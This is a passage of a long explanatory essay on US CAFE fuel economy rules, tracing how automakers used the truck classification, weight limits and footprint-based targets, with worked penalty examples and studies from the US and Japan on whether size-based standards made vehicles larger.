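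Subaru confirmed the change the same day in *Subaru 2005 Outback Classified as Light Truck* (Subaru of America, 2004), stating that the new Outback "was designed to be a light duty truck" and that it exceeded four of the five clearance minimums: breakover angle, departure angle, running clearance and axle clearance. The extra height probably brought three of these above the minimum, and the new bumper position helped with the departure angle. Subaru did not change the approach angle, since four were enough. Every Subaru already had four-wheel drive, so the Outback already met the other condition.

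Subaru said customers wanted "SUV-type features" such as higher clearance. Its chairman, Saito (2004), accused the newspaper of exploiting the controversy over NHTSA's pending changes, while the environmental group NRDC's *Go Truck Yourself* (2004) accused Subaru of making small adjustments to exploit a loophole. Both explanations can be partly true, because buyers may have liked the height that got the car classified as a truck. Subaru exceeded the 20 cm of clearance it needed, and it left the Forester, which looked more like an SUV, in the car category with a lower body. But *Consumer Reports* found that Subaru's car fleet was only 0.1 mpg above the standard for 2003, just before the company was to launch turbocharged Legacy cars that might have pushed it below. Demand for off-road ability also does not easily explain the sedan. About 95 percent of Outbacks were wagons, so the sedan did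 little for sales, but moving it to the truck fleet still helped the car average.

Hakim called this the first time an automaker had planned relatively minor changes to a sedan to make it a truck. Whether that is true depends on what counts as minor, since American Motors had done something similar with the Eagle 25 years earlier but also had to add four-wheel drive.

Subaru also sold the Baja, which shared the Outback's platform and had an open cargo bed just under three and a half feet long. The Baja failed the off-highway test but qualified as a truck because it had an open bed, and the rule set no minimum bed size.

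Among SUVs that qualified as off-road vehicles, the lowest breakover angle in NHTSA's notice was 14 degrees, exactly the legal minimum. The lowest approach angle was about 26 degrees and the lowest departure angle about 14, both below their minimums, which was allowed because a vehicle could fail one of the five criteria. These figures are what we would expect if makers designed to the limits, but they do not establish bunching, an excess of products just on the favourable side of a notch. That would require a count of models at each angle. NHTSA considered raising the minimums but worried that makers would respond with taller vehicles, which roll over more easily.

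### Above 8,500 pounds

The truck category also had upper limits. For model year 1980, NHTSA raised the GVWR limit to 8,500 pounds, which more than doubled the number of trucks covered. The statute would have allowed a limit of up to 10,000 pounds. Trucks still had no CAFE standard if they exceeded the GVWR limit, had a curb weight above 6,000 pounds, or had a frontal area above 45 square feet. The Ford Excursion, sold from model year 2000, and the Hummer H2, sold from model year 2003, both exceeded the GVWR limit.

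Suppose a company sells a million trucks that average exactly 20.7 mpg and adds 50,000 giant SUVs that get 12 mpg. If the SUVs count, they lower the average to 20.0 mpg, and the company owes a penalty of about $40 million, or roughly $800 per SUV. If it rates the SUVs at 8,600 pounds, they don't count and it owes nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why exceeding the weight limit was worth more for the heaviest SUVs than being classified as trucks instead of cars was for most crossovers.

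Public Citizen, a consumer group, listed the weight ratings of several large SUVs and argued that manufacturers had made them just heavy enough to escape the standards. General Motors replied that its heavy models had "sisters" below 8,500 pounds that carried as many people and cost less to buy and run, so customers chose the heavy ones for towing and hauling. DaimlerChrysler objected that including the heavy vehicles would save little fuel and only lower the truck fuel-economy average. Honda, which sold no trucks that heavy, was the only manufacturer that supported including them.

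The 8,500-pound limit probably mattered much less than the boundary between cars and light trucks. NHTSA counted about 500,000 vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. About 50,000 of these were SUVs, compared with the 4.0 million SUVs sold in 2001, and NHTSA described SUV sales in that range as stable. Manufacturers that escaped the standard by honestly giving a vehicle a higher weight rating also had to pay for stronger springs, brakes and tyres.

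### Other laws that favoured trucks

Fuel economy law was one of several laws that treated trucks differently, and each drew the line in its own place.

| Law | Difference for trucks | What makes a vehicle a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Import tariff, from 1964 | 25 percent on imported trucks, 2.5 percent on imported cars | Its design is mainly for carrying goods |
| Emission standards, from model year 1975 | In the 1990s, 75 to 175 percent more nitrogen oxides for most SUVs and pickups and all vans | It is a truck or derives from one; limits then vary with weight and payload |
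| Gas guzzler tax, 1978 | No tax, where an inefficient car now incurs up to $7,700 | NHTSA's fuel economy definition, as it stood in 1978 |
| Business deduction, 2003 | Up to $100,000 in the first year, against about $10,700 for a car | GVWR above 6,000 pounds |
| Safety standards | Later deadlines, such as 1991 for head restraints, which cars had to have from 1969 | A truck chassis or special off-road features, for vehicles that carry people |

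Unlike the other rules, the tariff burdened trucks. President Johnson imposed it in retaliation for European duties on American chicken. It protected trucks built in the United States, so Detroit faced less foreign competition in trucks than in sedans. Importers wanted their SUVs classified as cars for customs and as trucks for fuel economy, and they could get both. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled that the two-door Nissan Pathfinder was a passenger vehicle for customs purposes, so the duty on it was 2.5 percent.

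Emission law had separated trucks from cars even before Congress wrote the fuel economy act. Yacobucci explains that EPA treated light trucks as cars until 1975, and that the change followed a 1973 court case, won by International Harvester, in which the judges held that farm and business vehicles needed a separate class. In February 2000, EPA issued a rule that put all cars and light trucks under the same limits by model year 2009. Environmental groups feared that makers would "bulk up" trucks past 8,500 pounds to escape the limits, so EPA created another class for passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, starting in 2004. NHTSA faced a similar choice for fuel economy, but by then it had only begun to ask for comments.

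The business deduction distinguished vehicles only by weight. A 1984 law had capped the yearly write-off on business cars, to stop taxpayers from subsidising luxury models, but the cap did not apply to vehicles above 6,000 pounds. After Congress raised the immediate deduction for business equipment to $100,000 in 2003, a self-employed person who used a large SUV mostly for work could deduct nearly all of its price at once. A small pickup did not qualify, even if it carried lumber every day. Congress cut the limit for SUVs to $25,000 in October 2004.

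Under safety law, a minivan's class depended on its chassis. When asked whether different seats would change the class, NHTSA said they would not, because seats are not part of a chassis. So the feature that made a minivan a truck for fuel economy had no effect on its safety class. A reader commenting on Curbside Classic's *1984 Dodge Caravan/Plymouth Voyager 6 and 8 Passenger Seating* recalls that the cheapest early minivans came without head restraints, which would have been illegal in a car.

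These laws make the effect of CAFE hard to isolate, because a large SUV benefited from all of them at once and any of them could have raised its sales. Their different definitions help somewhat, since a compact minivan or an Outback benefited from being classed as a light truck under CAFE but did not qualify for the heavy-vehicle deduction.

### Why the gap lasted

The 1980 rule established a truck standard of 21.0 mpg for 1985. NHTSA set it at the level of the weakest manufacturer, which it identified as Ford, because the domestic companies were in financial trouble. But gasoline became cheaper, several carmakers lobbied for relief, as the EIA recounts, and NHTSA lowered the 1985 standard to 19.5 mpg. It cut the standard again in 1990. In the early 1990s, NHTSA raised it by a tenth of a mile per gallon a year until the standard reached 20.7 mpg in 1996, and NHTSA (2002) lists the same number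 for every year through 2004.

Congress considered stricter rules several times but did not pass them. In 1990 Senator Richard Bryan proposed that every company raise its average fuel economy by 20 percent by 1995 and 40 percent by 2001. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and a majority of senators supported the bill, but in September only 57 voted to end debate, when 60 were needed. In March 2002 the Senate voted 62 to 38 to replace a target of 36 mpg with an instruction to NHTSA to study the issue and set its own standards. Two failed bills from 2003 would have raised the truck standard to 27.5 mpg by 2011 and extended the truck category to 10,000 pounds, which would have removed most of both notches. The Senate's energy bill that year would have frozen the standard for "pickup trucks". Yacobucci pointed out that no statute or regulation defined that term.

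In April 1994, NHTSA announced plans to set truck standards for model years 1998 to 2006. Before it could finish, Congress attached a rider to the transport budget of November 1995. The rider barred the agency from spending money to "prepare, propose, or promulgate" a standard that differed from the existing ones. Congress renewed the rider every year through fiscal 2001 and dropped it in December 2001. But the law required 18 months' notice, so NHTSA had to set the standard for 2004 within a few months. NHTSA's *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standard, Model Year 2004* left the standard at 20.7 mpg.

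NHTSA later wrote that the freeze had also kept it from reviewing the definitions of cars and trucks, although the rider mentioned only standards. The agency may have judged that moving vehicles to a different category would amount to setting a new standard for them, or it may not have wanted to risk angering Congress. The definitions stayed the same while trucks' share of the market grew. With standards fixed at 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for trucks, the average required across the whole market depended on the mix of the two. It would have been 25.8 mpg at the 1980 truck share and was 23.6 mpg at the 2001 share. ACEEE finds that the actual average for cars and trucks together drifted down from 1990 to 2004.

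By then the largest American companies had the most to lose. In model year 2002 General Motors averaged 19.9 mpg on trucks, Ford 20.3 and DaimlerChrysler 20.4, all below the truck standard before credits, while Honda averaged 25.3 and Toyota 22.1. SUVs and pickups also earned the three companies far more per vehicle than small cars did. The United Auto Workers, whose members built them, sided with the companies in 1990 and again in 2002. NHTSA's notice of 2003 cites a government model in which raising the truck standard by 0.6 mpg a year would mean 86,000 fewer jobs nationally in 2015 and 16,000 fewer by 2025. The agency called such projections considerably uncertain, but even a rough estimate of job losses gave a senator from Michigan reason to oppose a higher standard.

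The companies' positions on the definition matched the vehicles they sold. Honda wanted SUVs and vans moved out of the truck category. Ford and General Motors saw no need for a change, and DaimlerChrysler warned that moving them would force the government to lower the car standard or eliminate vehicles that people valued. NHTSA had come to share some of that worry, writing in 2003 that the flat-floor criterion "may be essential to the minivan market" and that removing it might also discourage crossovers, which it considered safer and more efficient than large SUVs.

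## 2002 to 2012: targets tied to vehicle size, and whether they made vehicles bigger

In its December 2003 notice, NHTSA asked about the border between cars and trucks, and also whether one number should apply to every manufacturer within each category. A flat standard of 27.5 mpg applies equally to a company that sells only compacts and one that sells everything up to large sedans. The compact maker may meet it without effort, while the other company can comply by improving its engines, shrinking its cars or discounting the small ones. Between 2006 and 2012, regulators replaced the flat standards with targets that fall as a vehicle gets larger. This removed most of the incentive to sell small cars, and researchers soon asked whether it also encouraged manufacturers to sell bigger ones.

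### Downsizing and crash deaths

The main argument for the change came from *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards*, a 2002 report by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The economist Lave (2016), a member of the committee, writes in *A New CAFE* that the report was extensively peer reviewed. New cars had become much smaller and lighter in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and in the report's most disputed finding, a majority of the committee estimated that this had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 of the roughly 40,000 US traffic deaths in 1993. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more, and a short car has less structure in front of its occupants to absorb the impact.

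The estimate covers all the downsizing, but the committee attributed only some of it to CAFE, since gasoline prices also rose steeply in those years. The number of deaths the standards caused must therefore be lower than the published range, though nobody could say with much confidence how much lower.

Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented. They thought the relationship between weight and safety was too complex to measure with reasonable certainty, and the relationship between fuel economy and safety even more doubtful. One difficulty is that weight protects the people inside a vehicle partly at the expense of the people it hits. If every vehicle became lighter in the same proportion, the two effects might largely cancel, and the spread of weights on the road would matter more than the average. The disagreement matters to regulators because a fuel economy standard should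 not reward small cars if a larger average size saves lives, but should give priority to making the heaviest vehicles lighter if the spread is the main danger.

The committee also discussed targets that vary with weight. A heavier vehicle would have a lower target, so a maker could no longer get closer to compliance just by making its vehicles lighter. But the committee recognized that makers might then build heavier vehicles, which would burn more fuel.

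Besides safety, there was a commercial motive. The flat standard favoured foreign manufacturers, who sold smaller vehicles, over American ones. *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*, a blog post from the ICCT, a clean transport research group, concedes that NHTSA began the rulemaking primarily to relieve American companies of this disadvantage. The concession carries some weight because the post defends the resulting rule and was written by someone who worked on it for Honda.

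### Footprint or weight

The rulemaking took about two and a half years, with a proposal in August 2005 and a final rule in April 2006. NHTSA and the White House budget office considered weight, towing capacity, horsepower, interior volume, height and the number of seating rows. They chose footprint, the area between a vehicle's four wheels, calculated by multiplying its wheelbase by its track width.

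According to the ICCT post, DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors all asked for targets based on weight rather than footprint, as did Toyota and Nissan. They argued that weight tracks fuel economy more closely than size does and that regulators already used it in testing. Their request is good evidence that the government did not choose footprint over weight to please the American companies, though critics have often described the choice as a favour to Detroit and its pickups. As the post acknowledges, the request doesn't show that the companies preferred the existing flat standard to footprint.

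The strongest argument for basing targets on footprint rather than weight is that it gives makers more reason to use lightweight materials. Greene and Janet Hopson analysed a weight-based standard in 2003, and a paper attached to Michalek and Whitefoot's *Comment on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2018) gives Greene and Hopson's numbers. Adding 1 percent to a vehicle's weight lowers its fuel economy by about 0.6 percent. If the extra weight also lowers the target by 1 percent, the maker comes out 0.4 percent ahead. A maker that replaces steel with aluminium and cuts weight by 10 percent gains roughly 6 percent in fuel economy, but under a weight-based standard its target rises by about 10 percent, so it ends up further from compliance. Under a footprint standard the target doesn't change, so the whole 6 percent counts towards compliance. Volkswagen also told NHTSA in its comments that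 a weight-based system would reduce the incentive to cut weight.

Footprint is also harder to change than weight. A maker can add weight with thicker seats or more equipment, but to enlarge the footprint it has to move the wheels and change the floor, the suspension and much of the body. Europe nevertheless based its targets on weight in 2009, citing a lack of data on size. In 2013 the European Parliament voted to allow footprint as an alternative from 2020.

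Neither argument shows that changing footprint is costly enough to deter makers. *Automobile technology and tradeoffs*, a study of all models on the US market from 2005 to 2014, found that vehicles with larger footprints had better fuel economy, controlling for other attributes. It measured footprint as overall width times length, and the correlation may reflect differences it did not control for. But if the result holds, a maker that moves the wheels farther apart without adding weight or power loses little fuel economy and gets an easier target. Makers would then have more reason to enlarge vehicles, though doing so would cause less harm.

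NHTSA estimated the fuel economy that manufacturers could reach cost-effectively with footprints unchanged, then fitted a curve to the results. It reasoned that a company that shrank a model would raise both its average and its target, so there would be little incentive to change size in either direction. According to the paper that Michalek and Whitefoot attach, the agency did not test this quantitatively, although the Academy and others had warned about larger vehicles.

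### From trucks to cars

The 2006 rule covered light trucks for model years 2008 to 2011, and until 2010 a maker could still choose a flat standard. The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 then required NHTSA to base both the car and the truck standard on at least one attribute related to fuel economy, and to express each as a mathematical function. NHTSA therefore cannot return to a flat standard without new legislation. The act also required the combined fleet to reach at least 35 mpg by 2020. NHTSA's *Average Fuel Economy Standards Passenger Cars and Light Trucks Model Year 2011* (2009) introduced footprint targets for cars from model year 2011.

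From model year 2012, EPA set greenhouse gas standards alongside NHTSA's, using the same measure of size. Another joint rule in 2012 covered 2017 to 2025, but its CAFE standards were final only to 2021. NHTSA called its figures for the last four years "augural", as the National Academies' *Cost, Effectiveness, and Deployment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2015) explains. The rule also gave extra credits for pickup technology and raised standards more slowly for light trucks up to 2021, especially the larger ones. The ICCT post calls these "two huge breaks" for pickups.

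Politicians announced these standards as 35.5 mpg by 2016 and 54.5 mpg by 2025. Both were projections that depended on the sizes of vehicles people would buy. As DieselNet explains, each manufacturer's fleet-wide standard reflects the vehicles it chooses to produce. If the whole industry moves to larger vehicles, every company can comply while the country misses the announced figure. The 2007 act guards against this only for cars built in the United States. Each manufacturer's US-built cars must also meet a minimum average that does not depend on its own mix, but the act set no such minimum for trucks.

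### The target formula

Each vehicle gets a target, in miles per gallon:

target = 1 ÷ min( max( c × footprint + d, 1/a ), 1/b )

The footprint is in square feet, and c × footprint + d is a fuel allowance in gallons per mile that rises linearly with size. The "max" keeps the allowance from falling below 1/a, so even the smallest vehicles have targets no higher than *a* mpg. The "min" keeps it from rising above 1/b, so even the largest vehicles have targets no lower than *b* mpg. A manufacturer's standard for its car or truck fleet is the harmonic mean of its vehicles' targets, and the fleet's actual average must match or beat that standard.

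For model year 2014 the constants were as follows.

| | c | d | Highest target, a (mpg) | Lowest target, b (mpg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.0005308 | 0.004498 | 38.08 | 29.22 |
| Light trucks | 0.0004546 | 0.01331 | 31.30 | 23.09 |

Putting some sizes through the formula gives these targets:

| Footprint (square feet) | Car target (mpg) | Truck target (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 38.1 | 31.3 |
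| 41 | 38.1 | 31.3 |
| 45 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| 50 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| 56 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| 66 | 29.2 | 23.1 |

Both curves are flat up to 41 square feet. The car curve becomes flat again at 56 and the truck curve at 66, which is about the footprint of a full-size pickup. Stretching a pickup beyond 66 square feet therefore did not earn it an easier target. The ICCT post cites this as evidence against the claim that the system favours pickups, since the largest trucks must meet the same target as somewhat smaller ones.

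### The Honda Fit and the value of a square foot

The Honda Fit, a small hatchback, is often used to illustrate how strict the rules are for small cars. Its axles are about 8.2 feet apart and its wheels 4.8 feet apart from side to side, which gives a footprint of 39 square feet. A five-seat, non-hybrid car of this size that got 44 mpg on the CAFE test, or roughly 35 mpg on the window sticker, would have beaten its model year 2014 target by almost 6 mpg and earned credits.

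By model year 2026 the position had reversed. Under the standards that NHTSA issued in 2022, the highest car target was 66.95 mpg, and a 44 mpg Fit would have missed it by 23 mpg. The penalty had risen to $17 per tenth of a mile per gallon, so a company that sold nothing but Fits would have owed

$17 × 230 = $3,910 per car

The calculation follows the regulation, but no company ever owed this penalty. Congress cut the penalty to zero in July 2025, and Honda's small cars are averaged with its many other models. The figure also can't explain why Honda stopped selling the Fit in the United States after model year 2020, because the highest car target was then about 49 mpg, which leaves a shortfall of around 5 mpg instead of 23.

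The Fit is also a poor example of an incentive to make cars bigger. The curve is flat below 41 square feet, so enlarging the car from 39 to 40 would not have lowered its target. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014), a working paper on rules of this type, puts the Fit at 40 square feet, which is also on the flat part of the curve. Small cars in 2026 were hurt mainly by how strict the targets had become.

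The incentive starts at 41 square feet. In model year 2014, growing from 41 to 42 lowered a car's target from 38.08 to 37.33 mpg. At the $5.50 rate, that was worth about $41 to a one-model company below its standard. Under the 2026 curve the same square foot lowered the target by about 1.5 mpg, worth about $250 at $17 per tenth. For a company with many models, an extra square foot on one vehicle on the sloping part of the curve is worth approximately

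10 × penalty rate × c × (the fleet's standard)²

because the longer vehicle adds *c* gallons per mile to the total allowance of its fleet. For a 2014 car fleet with a standard of 34 mpg, this comes to $34.

These sums are small compared with the other changes in value and cost when a car gets bigger. Car buyers value an extra square foot at $340 to $2,000, according to studies cited in Whitefoot (2013), *Product design & market responses to footprint-based fuel economy standards*. She assumes that production costs rise in proportion to footprint, so adding a square foot to a 41-square-foot car that costs $15,000 to build would cost about $370. A company will not enlarge a car for $41 of relief if its buyers are indifferent to size, but it may if they would already pay nearly enough to cover the added cost. The incentive would exceed $41 if the company treated the standard as a law it had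 to obey, because a lower target would then save it the cost of the next-cheapest improvement in fuel economy.

Reclassifying a car as a truck lowered its fuel economy target far more than adding a square foot to its footprint did. In 2014, a 45-square-foot car had a target of 35.2 mpg, while a truck of the same size had a target of 29.6 mpg. At the penalty rate of $5.50 per tenth of an mpg, the difference was worth $309 per vehicle. A car would have had to grow by ten square feet to get the same reduction without becoming a truck. Footprint targets were meant to stop makers from complying by building smaller vehicles, and they left the old gap between car and truck targets in place.

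### A simulation of the US market

In *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) tested NHTSA's reasoning with a model of the US car market. The model included 473 vehicles from the twenty largest companies, counting versions with different engines separately. Each simulated company chose the price, footprint, acceleration and fuel-saving technology of each of its vehicles to maximize its profit under the model year 2014 standards. Engineering simulations supplied the trade-offs between these features. A larger footprint adds weight, which makes a vehicle slower and less fuel-efficient unless the company spends money on technology. Because each company's best choice depends on what its rivals sell, the model solves for an equilibrium in which no company could increase its profit by changing only its own choices.

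How much buyers value size, speed and fuel economy is hard to estimate because large vehicles differ from small ones in many other ways, so Whitefoot and Skerlos ran the model over the range of values in earlier studies. In the model, sales-weighted average vehicle size increased by 2 to 32 percent, except where buyers cared little about size and a great deal about acceleration. The increase lowered average fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg and raised carbon dioxide emissions by 5 to 15 percent. Manufacturers had a stronger incentive to enlarge light trucks than cars, which could widen the differences in size that worried the Academy's dissenters.

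Science & Enterprise's *Fuel Economy Standards Create Incentives for Larger Vehicles* reports that size rose in 20 of 21 scenarios. Whitefoot's 2013 slides list 21 cases and appear to include two decreases, of 1.4 and 1.0 square feet. Both occur where buyers want speed and care little about size, so the paper's exception covers them whichever count is right.

The slides also show that the model capped the growth of each vehicle's footprint at 10 percent. The average footprint started at about 50 square feet, so with sales unchanged it could have risen by at most about 5 square feet. It rose by more than that in 13 of the 21 cases, and by 16 square feet in one. The rest of the increase must have come from sales shifting towards larger vehicles. The footprint rule rewards this shift as much as it rewards redesigning vehicles to be larger, because the standard depends on the mix of vehicles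 sold.

The sales-mix part of the estimate is probably less reliable than the redesign part. As Whitefoot acknowledges, her demand model ignores differences in taste between buyers. In such a model, a person who gives up a compact is about as likely to switch to a pickup as to another compact with the same market share. That makes it too easy to sell large vehicles to people who want small ones. In the most extreme case, the average new vehicle becomes as large as a full-size pickup, which is hard to believe. Other assumptions could push the estimate down, such as the 10 percent limit, which rules out larger redesigns.

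In the University of Michigan press release *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (Moore 2011), Steven Skerlos said the answer was "probably somewhere in the middle". The middle of the range is still a large effect. But the fuel loss is measured against a case where vehicles and sales stay the same, so it doesn't tell us how a flat standard would have performed. The study is stronger as evidence against NHTSA's claim that the incentive was close to zero than as a forecast of how much vehicles would grow, although Whitefoot noted that by model year 2013 average footprints were above the projections.

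### Weight steps in Japan

Japan's standards allow a more direct test because they vary with weight in steps. The government divides cars into weight classes and sets the target for each class at the best fuel economy achieved in it. The standards adopted in 2001 had nine classes, and those adopted in 2007 had sixteen. A car just below the boundary between two classes faces a noticeably higher target than one just above it, so adding a few kilograms can help a car meet its target as much as a real improvement in efficiency.

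Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching at these boundaries. They compared the number of vehicles at each weight with the number expected without the boundaries, which they estimated by fitting a smooth curve to the weights further away. In an invented example, the curve predicts 50 models in each 10-kilogram band around a boundary, but 130 appear in the band immediately above it, an excess of 80. If the bands below the boundary are short by about 80 models in total, those models probably moved up in weight, and the width of the gap they left indicates how far.

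*Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports the published paper's estimate that carmakers made 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. The evidence that the rule caused the increase is much better than anything available for the US curve, because buyers may like heavier cars but have no reason to prefer one just above a government weight boundary.

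Extra weight burns fuel and makes a car more dangerous to people outside it. In their 2014 draft, Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at about $1 billion a year. They called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it depends on the value they assign to a life and on how strongly weight affects deaths. Their published comparison of whole policies rests on firmer evidence. In 2009 Japan began subsidizing individual models that exceeded a fuel economy threshold for their weight. A maker could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight to reach an easier threshold, or both. Ito and Sallee compared models from 2008 and 2012, inferred the cost of each kind of change from the makers' choices, and used those costs to simulate other policies. In the simulations, weight-based targets were cheaper than a flat standard without credit trading, but twice as costly as a flat standard with it.

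Adding weight may also have slowed the development of better engines. In *Do Regulatory Loopholes Distort Technical Change?*, Konishi and Managi compare models that faced steep and shallow steps, before and after the 2007 standards. Where the steps were steeper, makers added more weight and improved fuel economy technology less, even after accounting for the weight. By the largest estimate, each unit of steepness reduced that improvement by 19 percentage points. That is roughly a third of the 60 percent or so by which Japanese cars would have improved between 2004 and 2012 if their weight and other attributes had stayed constant. The study leaves out hybrids, which were an important part of Japan's progress.

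Konishi and Managi also report that a Japanese company that misses the standard pays a fine of only one million yen, or about $10,000 in total. Carmakers still met the targets years early, plausibly because they feared for their reputations and feared government orders. The distortion occurred even though the fine was small, which is one more reason to treat the $41 above as a lower estimate of what a square foot was worth to an American company.

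### Why the US curve leaves no pile-up

Researchers can't repeat the bunching test on most of the American curve, because it slopes instead of moving in steps. Under a stepped rule, extra weight makes the target easier only when the car crosses a boundary, so makers that respond all stop at the same few weights. On a slope, each extra square foot makes the target a little easier. One model might grow by half a square foot and another by two, depending on costs and buyers, so vehicles don't cluster at particular sizes. The whole distribution shifts toward larger sizes and keeps its shape, just as it would if buyers had simply begun to want larger vehicles.

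The regulation rounds each target to a hundredth of a mile per gallon, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal rules, so the slope is technically a series of small steps. But at a penalty of $5.50 per tenth of a mile per gallon, each step was worth only 55 cents per vehicle, too little to justify changing the position of the wheels.

Bunching could still appear at the top of the slope, because a truck maker that enlarges its vehicles to lower their targets has no reason to go past 66 square feet. But full-size pickups already cluster around that size because of standard beds and cabs, so bunching there would be hard to interpret. At the bottom of the slope, 41 square feet, the incentive to enlarge begins, which would tend to thin out the models near that point. A researcher who found no bunching with the usual methods would have learned very little about whether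 the rule made vehicles bigger.

A slope may therefore do as much harm as a set of steps but leave much weaker evidence. In Japan about 90 percent of vehicles kept their weight, many of them presumably because the next boundary was too far away. In the United States, makers have some reason to enlarge every model between the two flat parts of the curve. But footprint costs more to change than weight, and American companies can buy credits instead of enlarging their vehicles, which Japanese companies could not. The Japanese result makes it likely that US makers responded to the slope, but it can't show by how much.

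### A flat standard with credit trading

Ito and Sallee find that a flat standard with trading costs half as much, but they also argue that tying targets to size can lower costs when there is no trading. In their example, a flat standard demands a much larger improvement from a Honda Accord with a 3.5-litre engine than from a smaller Volkswagen Jetta. The last gallon saved on the Accord is then far more expensive than the last gallon saved on the Jetta, so the country could save the same fuel for less by demanding less of the Accord and more of the Jetta. Targets that vary with size do this only imperfectly, because size is a rough guide to cost, and they also distort vehicle size.

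Letting carmakers trade credits equalizes their costs without basing targets on vehicle size. If Volkswagen can save a gallon more cheaply than Honda, it does so and sells Honda the credit, and neither company gains by making its cars bigger. Koichiro Ito made this point in 2018, when US law had already allowed such trades for several years, and he thought a switch to a flat standard, with the same target for every size, was within reach.

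The American market for credits was less efficient than the one in the simulation. Companies negotiated trades one at a time, without public prices, according to Michalek and Whitefoot, who recommended an open market. A maker that has to buy credits from a direct competitor on those terms may well prefer to enlarge its vehicles. Even with trading, a flat standard would also have brought back both complaints that led to footprint targets. Companies that sold large vehicles would have had to pay those that sold small ones, and making cars smaller would again have helped a company comply. Accepting some waste to avoid a flat standard is much easier to justify under the Academy majority's estimate of crash deaths than under the dissent's view.

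Whitefoot suggested flattening the curve, which would be compatible with the 2007 act. A flatter curve gives automakers less reason to enlarge their vehicles, but if it is too flat, they have a reason to shrink them again. She considered it extremely difficult to design a standard with no incentive in either direction, because the slope that would leave a model's size unaffected depends on production costs and buyers' tastes, which differ between models and change over time.

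## 2009 to 2026: crossovers built to count as trucks, and a new truck definition

In 2009, NHTSA moved the smaller two-wheel-drive SUVs into the car category. Makers could still keep a family vehicle in the truck category by giving it all-wheel drive, which counts legally as four-wheel drive, or a third row of seats. In September 2026, NHTSA published a rule that will end most of this by moving most crossovers into the car category from model year 2030. The rule also lowers the fuel economy standards for both categories, and Congress had already abolished the penalty for missing them.

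### A court objects to the "SUV loophole"

Environmental and consumer groups sued over the April 2006 rule that first tied truck targets to footprint. They included the Center for Biological Diversity, the Sierra Club, Public Citizen, Environmental Defense and NRDC. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in May 2007 and ruled against NHTSA that November. After the government asked it to reconsider, the panel replaced its opinion in August 2008 with one that still went against the agency, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*.

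In the new opinion, *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit found the rule "arbitrary and capricious" on several grounds. NHTSA had put no monetary value on carbon emissions and had left out some vehicles with a GVWR between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. It had also set no backstop, meaning a minimum average that would hold however large vehicles became. The judges also listed NHTSA's "failure to close the SUV loophole". One of the three judges, Eugene Siler, dissented in part.

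Under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, a court asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation. If not, the court sends the rule back. The judges did not write their own truck definition, so NHTSA could respond by changing the definition a lot or a little, or perhaps by defending the old one better.

### Two-wheel-drive SUVs become cars

The agency changed the truck definition a little in its next fuel economy rule, which came out in March 2009, seven months after the second opinion, and covered model year 2011. The trade publication SEMA News reported at the time that the rule put two-wheel-drive SUVs in the passenger car category.

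According to the Department of Energy, from model year 2011 a two-wheel-drive SUV with a GVWR of 6,000 pounds or less no longer counted as a light truck, while the four-wheel-drive version of the same model still did. Two vehicles with the same body and seats could therefore belong to different fleets because one had a driven rear axle.

The classification of vans also changed. A cargo van without rear seats was a truck because it had more room for cargo than for passengers. The same van with rear seats was generally a car, though it could still qualify as a truck if it had a third row. NHTSA had treated the two versions alike in 1977 because they shared a chassis, but that no longer determined how they were classified.

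The Department of Energy counted nearly 1.1 million SUVs in model year 2011 that were classified as cars but would have been classified as trucks a year earlier. They made up 9.4 percent of that year's light-duty sales. Most SUVs were still classified as trucks.

The effect on fuel use was probably modest. On the 2014 curves, a vehicle with a footprint of 45 square feet had a target of 35.2 mpg as a car and 29.6 mpg as a truck. If every reclassified SUV was that size and improved by the full difference, each would save about 65 gallons over 12,000 miles. One model year of these SUVs would save about 71 million gallons a year, less than the United States burns in five hours. The saving would grow as each new model year reached the road. But it depends on makers improving the vehicles, and they had two other ways to respond.

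### All-wheel drive and third rows

A maker could move a crossover back into the truck fleet by selling it with all-wheel drive, if it also passed the clearance test. For example, the two-wheel-drive version of a 45-square-foot crossover might get 34 mpg and the all-wheel-drive version 32, because the extra shafts and gears add weight and friction. These figures are invented, but the targets are those for 2014.

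| | Two-wheel drive | All-wheel drive |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Car | Truck |
| Fuel economy | 34 mpg | 32 mpg |
| Target | 35.2 mpg | 29.6 mpg |
| Result | 1.2 below | 2.4 above |
| Fuel per 12,000 miles | 353 gallons | 375 gallons |

The all-wheel-drive version burns 22 more gallons a year but improves the maker's standing against its fuel economy targets by 3.6 mpg. At the penalty rate of the time, $5.50 per tenth of an mpg, that was worth up to $198 a vehicle. The maker could also charge extra for all-wheel drive, which many buyers wanted for snow or resale value. All-wheel drive became much more common on crossovers in the following years, but makers would also have sold more of it if they were only following demand.

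A vehicle with three rows of seats could count as a truck without any off-road ability. In 2003 NHTSA had been unsure whether folding seats were enough or whether the seats had to come out. The rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) settled this in the makers' favour, but only for vehicles with at least three rows as standard equipment. These counted as trucks if the seats behind the front could fold away or come out to leave a flat cargo floor. A minivan or large crossover could therefore qualify with two-wheel drive and any ground clearance, though a two-row vehicle like the PT Cruiser could no longer qualify this way.

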